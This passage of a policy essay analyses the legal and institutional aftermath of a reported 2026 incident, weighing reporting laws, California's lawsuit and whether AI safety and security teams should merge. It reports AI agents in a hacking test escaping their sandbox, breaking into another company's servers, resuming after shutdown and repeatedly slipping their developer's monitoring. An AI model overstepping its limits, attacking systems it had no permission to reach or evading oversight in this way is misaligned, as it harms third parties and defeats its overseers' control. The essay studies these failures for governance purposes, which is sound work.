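| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, in 72 hours | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred | The same doubts apply |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but without fines until August 2026 | OpenAI, to the AI Office, in five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | A serious incident | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch |
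| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No, reporting started 11 September 2026 | JFrog, to a national response team and ENISA, in 24 hours | A malicious actor exploits a flaw in the product | Only if the agents count as a malicious actor |
| GDPR | Yes | Hugging Face, to a data protection authority, in 72 hours | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | Only if the agents reached such data |
| California data-breach law | Yes | Hugging Face, to affected residents, in 30 days | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted data | Only if the agents took such data |

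Only one AI law, a European one, clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. The cybersecurity laws might have required reports from two other companies, but neither could have explained why the agents attacked.

Criminal law doesn't fit well either. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, people would call it cyber-espionage and a likely violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. But that law generally requires intentional access to a computer. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test, and there is no evidence that they meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' choices to the company, which would be a new use of the law.

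### Calls for a stronger California law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after announcing the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

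These proposals address what went wrong in July, when OpenAI had monitors but wasn't running them on its hacking tests. They would also make OpenAI's rivals pay for precautions that it had already begun to adopt. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that smaller competitors may find such costs harder to afford. Burdening competitors may be part of OpenAI's motive, but that isn't a good argument against monitoring, since a small developer's agent can break into a server too. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the rule only to models above a certain level of hacking ability.

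The timing made quick action unlikely. California's legislature had to pass its bills for the year by 31 August, ten days after the request.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has also become more critical of its scope. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but that the work wasn't finished. By September, Pho reported, he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about certain incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was injured. Those incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested and a critical failure of a developer's controls. Both descriptions fit the break-in well. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident increased the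 risk of serious harm, but it couldn't have argued that the absence of deception exempted it from reporting.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging another California law, AB 2013, arguing that its requirement to publish summaries of training data violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling could undermine other AI disclosure laws. Incident reports are probably safer than public summaries, because a confidential report to a state office is less like forcing a company to speak in public. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework looks more vulnerable.

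The New York office that will administer the RAISE Act can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. This would spare developers from sending several versions of the same report, but New York's reporting rules would then have any gaps that the federal standard has.

### The attorneys general turn to consumer law

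State officials acted without waiting for a better reporting law. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in. They wrote that the break-in might have violated state and federal law, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (quoted in Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued his own subpoena on 30 September.

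The officials used both security and safety terms. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office called the event an "AI Security Breach" in the headline of its announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, while Attorney General Dave Sunday warned about "public safety". The office also wrote that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although the model was still in testing when it escaped. That mistake could matter in court, because a company's duties to customers who buy its product differ from its duties to strangers whom its experiment puts at risk.

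California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes the case as one about "Cybersecurity Incidents", but the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53 or a cybersecurity law.

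The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, while it broke its own policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To win on deception, he has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people. He doesn't have to prove that a model deceived anyone or that a catastrophe became more likely, and he doesn't have to classify the failure as a safety or security issue.

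SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Its penalties go up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total penalty under that law depends heavily on whether a court counts each misleading statement or each person it misled as a violation. The two laws can also overlap, because a practice that breaks another law may be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

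Public nuisance law covers things that harm or endanger a community or a large number of people, and officials have traditionally used it against polluters and other hazards. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That ruling helps explain why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew. He alleges that it tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

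OpenAI's own account gives him some support, because the company deliberately removed safeguards and its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. But OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might misbehave without foreseeing that hundreds of them would attack an outside company. Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape.

The break-in ended in July, but Bonta wants a judge to order changes, so he also needs to show a continuing danger. The complaint therefore describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that became known afterwards, including some on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September, Axios reported a far higher figure, "tens of thousands" of incidents, but that covered several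 organisations and included failed attempts.

The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's August report on how the company discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes in the complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the report, OpenAI said that one of its own security alerts had led it to the agents on 19 July. If Bonta's version is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed more badly, but even in OpenAI's version the alert came more than a week after the agents got back online.

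Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

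OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He called the problem "misaligned model activity" and pointed to the independent investigation and to OpenAI's technical report and stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

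Other companies have the same problem, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. This argument is weaker against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. No court has decided either claim yet.

Federal action had produced less by the autumn. Dempsey runs the Cybersecurity Law Center at the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. He listed investigations by authorities including the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, along with bills, pledges and task forces, and suspected that a lot of this activity might be "churn".

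So far, officials have relied mainly on consumer protection law and, to a lesser extent, on public nuisance and data privacy law. This is probably in part because these laws already let attorneys general demand documents and sue, whatever the type of failure. But they work slowly and mostly after the damage is done. California learned about the 80 losses of control through an investigation that began in September, when some may already have been months old.

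## Should safety and security be kept apart, merged or joined by a third category?

A state attorney general can sue over an AI failure without classifying it, but a company has to assign someone to handle it. Some people want to keep safety and security separate, some want to merge them, and others want to add a third category for misalignment. These proposals are partly compatible, because a company can keep its specialists separate and still have one procedure for emergencies.

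### Keeping them apart

Lin and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks need different tools, and that clear terms help funders decide what to pay for and lawmakers decide what to require. They compare AI to a building, where protecting against earthquakes or faulty wiring is a separate job from keeping out burglars. Separate teams also make it clear who is responsible for a problem. If everyone knows that the security team deals with stolen passwords, they can report a theft to the right people and hold them accountable if nothing is done.

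*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance at a large European company, makes a similar case about the EU's AI Act. Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 13 and 14 require that people can interpret and oversee high-risk systems. The lawyer had met policymakers who thought alignment was "some sort of security ideal". A regulator with that view might be satisfied with a system that resists hackers, even if nobody understands why it makes its decisions.

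The lawyer admits that a strict division could leave teams working in isolation from each other. The post lists deceptive agents under safety and agents that copy themselves to other computers under security. An agent that deceives its developer to copy itself fits both categories, so each team might assume that the other is dealing with it.

Lin and colleagues would keep the concepts separate but combine the response. They recommend integrated incident response, teams with mixed expertise, and monitoring for both accidents and break-ins. This is a good answer to the worry about silos, but in giving it they concede much of the case for merging.

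### Merging them

Merging makes most sense when nobody knows the cause of a failure yet. Lin and colleagues describe two ways a medical AI might go wrong. A flaw in an X-ray image may cause an error, or an attacker may have poisoned the model's training data. The hospital could see the same wrong diagnosis either way. If it sends the problem to people who only look for accidents, they may never discover an attack.

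Every hand-over between teams is a chance to lose information. If staff pass a warning on three times, and each hand-over preserves its meaning 90% of the time, only about 73% of warnings (0.9³) will reach the last team intact. Merging teams helps only if it reduces the number of hand-overs. Putting two groups in one large department doesn't solve the problem if they never talk to each other.

A merged team may also neglect half of its work. Qi and colleagues warn that specialists in attacks might reject a cheap safeguard that prevents accidents but not attacks. People used to dealing with accidents may overlook attackers, as happened in US rules on medical devices before 2014. Qi and colleagues therefore want risk managers to name both aims explicitly, whatever they call the field. A merged department could do this by giving each aim its own budget and targets, though it would then closely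 resemble two departments under one manager.

Using one word for both safety and security could also cause misunderstandings between countries. Qi and colleagues note that the US often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology than nuclear security technology, because sharing the latter might have revealed weaknesses in its own defences. A government that promised to share its work on "AI safety" might find that its partner expected details of how it protects model weights.

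### Adding a category for misalignment

Security responders can close the entry point, and safety engineers can make a harmful failure less frequent, without investigating what a model learned in training or whether newer models learned the same thing. Repairing the server in July 2026 didn't stop OpenAI's agents for long.

The idea of three categories predates that incident. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 work by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf that treats alignment, systems safety and security as distinct concepts. But naming a third category wouldn't have changed much in July without a third route for reports. That route would have to involve people who know how the company trained the model, preserve the transcripts, and let someone delay a restart until those people have examined the model's behaviour. OpenAI has begun to write rules along these lines.

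The main difficulty with a third category is that staff can't tell at first whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic initially blamed its models' break-ins on the test set-up and only later called them misalignment. If staff have to diagnose misalignment before they can use the category, they will use it too late. The two existing teams might also use it to pass on awkward cases.

A company can avoid both problems by routing cases according to visible behaviour, as OpenAI plans to do, and by adding alignment researchers to the response instead of handing the case over to them. If the cause turns out to be a badly configured server, the company has wasted some of the researchers' time.

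That extra work may be substantial. Suppose monitors flag 10,000 cases a year, an alignment researcher needs two hours for each, and 1% turn out to be serious. The company would need about 11 full-time researchers to find 100 serious cases. It would probably use AI to sort the cases first, but the AI might miss some of the serious ones.

### How nuclear power kept two systems

For decades, nuclear power has had separate systems for preventing accidents and preventing sabotage. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two groups of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the systems grew out of different fears. Governments guarded uranium and plutonium because a thief might use them to make a bomb. They developed safety standards to protect people from radiation, and mostly regarded reactor safety as each country's own business until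 the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across borders. Countries adopted four safety conventions over the next 11 years.

Separate systems for safety and security left a gap in the protection of powerful radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and factories. For a long time, officials treated these sources only as a safety matter. They considered them "self-protected" because anyone who stole one risked a dangerous dose. That reasoning failed once officials had to consider terrorists who were willing to die.

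Safety and security measures can also work against each other. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) gives the example of barriers that delay intruders but can also keep out the fire brigade or trap workers who need to escape. An exit that opens easily in a fire may let an attacker in. Armed guards can also be positioned in ways that put critical safety equipment in the line of fire.

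The 2010 report advises safety and security specialists to look for a design that satisfies both. If they can't find one, they should choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public:

overall risk = (chance of an accident × harm) + (chance of an attack × harm)

This rule is sensible but hard to apply. Engineers can often estimate the chance of a fire from experience. The report acknowledges that this is difficult to do for attacks, so the specialists may have to guess that half of the sum.

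Safety and security also conflict over how widely to share information. Plants become safer when their operators tell each other about faults, whereas security staff share details with as few people as possible. If a safety analysis identifies the most damaging sequence of failures, a saboteur could use it as a plan.

Many measures serve both safety and security. A reactor's containment building holds in radiation and also keeps out attackers, and a saboteur facing backup equipment has to destroy several targets instead of one. These overlaps and the conflicts are why the IAEA's advisers want closer cooperation. In 2023 they called for an integrated safety and security culture, training in which each group teaches the other, and a single glossary, because the IAEA's separate glossaries gave some terms different meanings. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety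 and Nuclear Security* (2024) compiles guidance for regulators.

The advisers stopped short of recommending a full merger. A task force suggested in 2009 that the IAEA might eventually combine its safety standards and security guidance under one commission, but this hadn't happened by 2023. The advisers also didn't think merging the basic principles would be simple, because a country's security system needs elements with no real safety equivalent, such as criminal penalties and border officers who look for stolen material.

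Canada, Sweden, the UK and the US each have one regulator for nuclear safety and security, while Australia and France each use two. The IAEA says that having one regulator lets officials consider both safety and security in every decision and avoid conflicting regulations. But even a single regulator has to rely on the police and intelligence agencies for some of the security work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* also requires plant operators to assess possible harm to both safety and security before changing equipment, procedures or access. Operators don't have to decide which category a change belongs to.

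### Does joint analysis find more hazards?

Industrial engineers have methods for analysing safety and security together. Singhal mentions IEC TR 63069, a guide to using the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 alongside the security standard IEC 62443. He also cites a method that William Young and Nancy Leveson described in 2014. Analysts using it start with the losses they consider unacceptable, then derive the constraints that would prevent them.

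An AI developer could apply this to a hacking test. One unacceptable loss is damage to another company, so one constraint is that nothing in the test may reach the internet. The analysts then list the ways this constraint could fail. An engineer might misconfigure the network, an outsider might open a connection, or the agent might find a flaw and get out by itself. The analysts could miss the outsider if they looked only for accidents, or the agent if they looked only for human attackers.

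Joint analysis should also be better at finding conflicts between safety and security measures. A security team may list a locked door as a solution, and a safety team may not know about it until someone installs it. Separate lists of hazards could therefore both omit the hazard that the door creates.

These are reasons to expect better results, but they aren't measurements. The medical device rules provide some indirect evidence, since they show that a safety process can miss attacks, but they don't show that a joint team does better than two separate teams that compare notes. A fair test would give both arrangements the same system and the same total hours, then count the serious hazards each found. Ideally, the researchers would use an older system whose later failures they already knew.

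### What AI companies can borrow

The American rule about changes would suit AI developers. Before a company restarts a test, loosens a filter or gives an agent new access, it could require someone to check the effects on both safety and security. It could also follow the 2010 report's advice to have a single chain of command in an emergency and to hold joint exercises. In the report's example, intruders enter a plant and try to cause an accident, so a security problem soon becomes a safety problem too. An AI company might rehearse an agent escaping through a security hole that a human attacker left open.

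AI developers already face conflicts between security and safety. When OpenAI blocked access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it contained a dangerous model but also kept METR's investigators from questioning it.

Other parts of the nuclear experience are less useful for AI. Nuclear safety and security specialists are both mostly trying to prevent a release of radiation, so when they disagree they can compare risks in the same units. AI companies have to compare harms as different as a stolen password and a biological weapon. Governments also use intelligence that nuclear operators don't have to define the "design basis threat", the kind of attack a plant must be able to withstand, whereas AI developers largely choose their own threat models.

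The most important difference between a reactor and an AI agent is that the agent may try to escape its controls, so it can be both the equipment that fails and the intruder. Nuclear plants also face insider threats, but those insiders are people whose backgrounds an employer can check and whom a court can punish. This difference is a good reason to add a route for misalignment, even though nuclear power has managed with two categories.

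A large developer should probably keep separate specialists, put one person in charge of each incident, and call in alignment researchers whenever a model gets around a control. A small company that only uses other companies' models can't retrain them, so it might as well have one team that handles everything and knows whom to contact at the developer.

### Have AI developers emptied the engineering terms?

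None of these arrangements will help much if the people responsible for "safety" do something other than safety work. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using established engineering terms for weaker practices.

Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks but society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI has no comparable limit and that developers have set their own instead.

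This affects safety cases, which engineers normally use to argue that a system stays within a limit set beforehand for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Google DeepMind's framework describes a target "set based on a safety case", which reverses the usual order. Other developers claim, for example, that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying how large a catastrophe or how small a probability they mean.

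They worry most about military use. An official who approves equipment may assume from the words "safety case" that a system meets military standards. They criticise a US Defense Department task force for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of using established safety methods. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific design against specific requirements, because no single test could cover every kind of vehicle.

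Their examples of the consequences come from Gaza. They say Israel's military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, which left out children without phones.

These are serious examples of inadequate testing, but they don't show that loose terminology caused it. An army in a hurry might have used the same systems even if nobody had misused the term "safety case". To establish the link, researchers would need approval documents showing that officials relied on the terminology, and much of that material is probably classified.

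Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed claims about models acting autonomously to cause harm as speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Developers should keep running general tests of hacking ability, even though these can't show that a product is safe, because they can reveal hazards, and an ordinary safety analysis begins by identifying hazards.

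Their central demand, that someone other than the developer should decide how much risk is acceptable in a given use, is still reasonable. Setting a limit as precise as Starr's would be hard, though, because nobody has decades of accident records for autonomous agents.

### Do the frameworks blame the model?

Singhal makes a related complaint about frontier safety frameworks, which he regards as security documents. One of his reasons is that they mostly enforce a boundary around the model, while safety also depends on the people who use it. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society's safety from guns depends on its laws, training and customs.

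He then argues that the frameworks put the blame in the wrong place. A model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. When the model does something unexpected, its developer says it "went rogue", which leaves those people out of the explanation. Singhal uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in the model. He wants incident reports to identify who made the relevant decisions. He also wants developers that keep their methods secret to be required to prove that their model didn't cause a reported harm.

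Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess harm after release and assign responsibilities within the company. He replies that the developer still selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. This is a strong argument for outside oversight, but a weaker one for relabelling the frameworks. Governments define the threats that nuclear plants must resist, and people still call that security. Likewise, a developer that approved its own safety case would be doing bad safety work rather than security work.

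The claim about blame fits some of the evidence from 2026. OpenAI's phrase "misaligned model activity", for example, draws attention to the model and away from the staff who ran the tests. But calling a model misaligned can also lead investigators back to the people who trained it, as OpenAI's inquiry into its training rewards did.

Singhal also goes too far when he says that a model is rogue only relative to a line its developers drew. That may be true when agents leave each other messages, which one company might allow and another forbid. But breaking into Hugging Face was rogue whatever OpenAI's policy was, because Hugging Face hadn't given permission.

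He claims only that the frameworks have the wrong name, not that they are ineffective, so renaming them wouldn't by itself make anyone safer. Asking who made each decision and why would be more useful, and this can be done whatever the frameworks are called.
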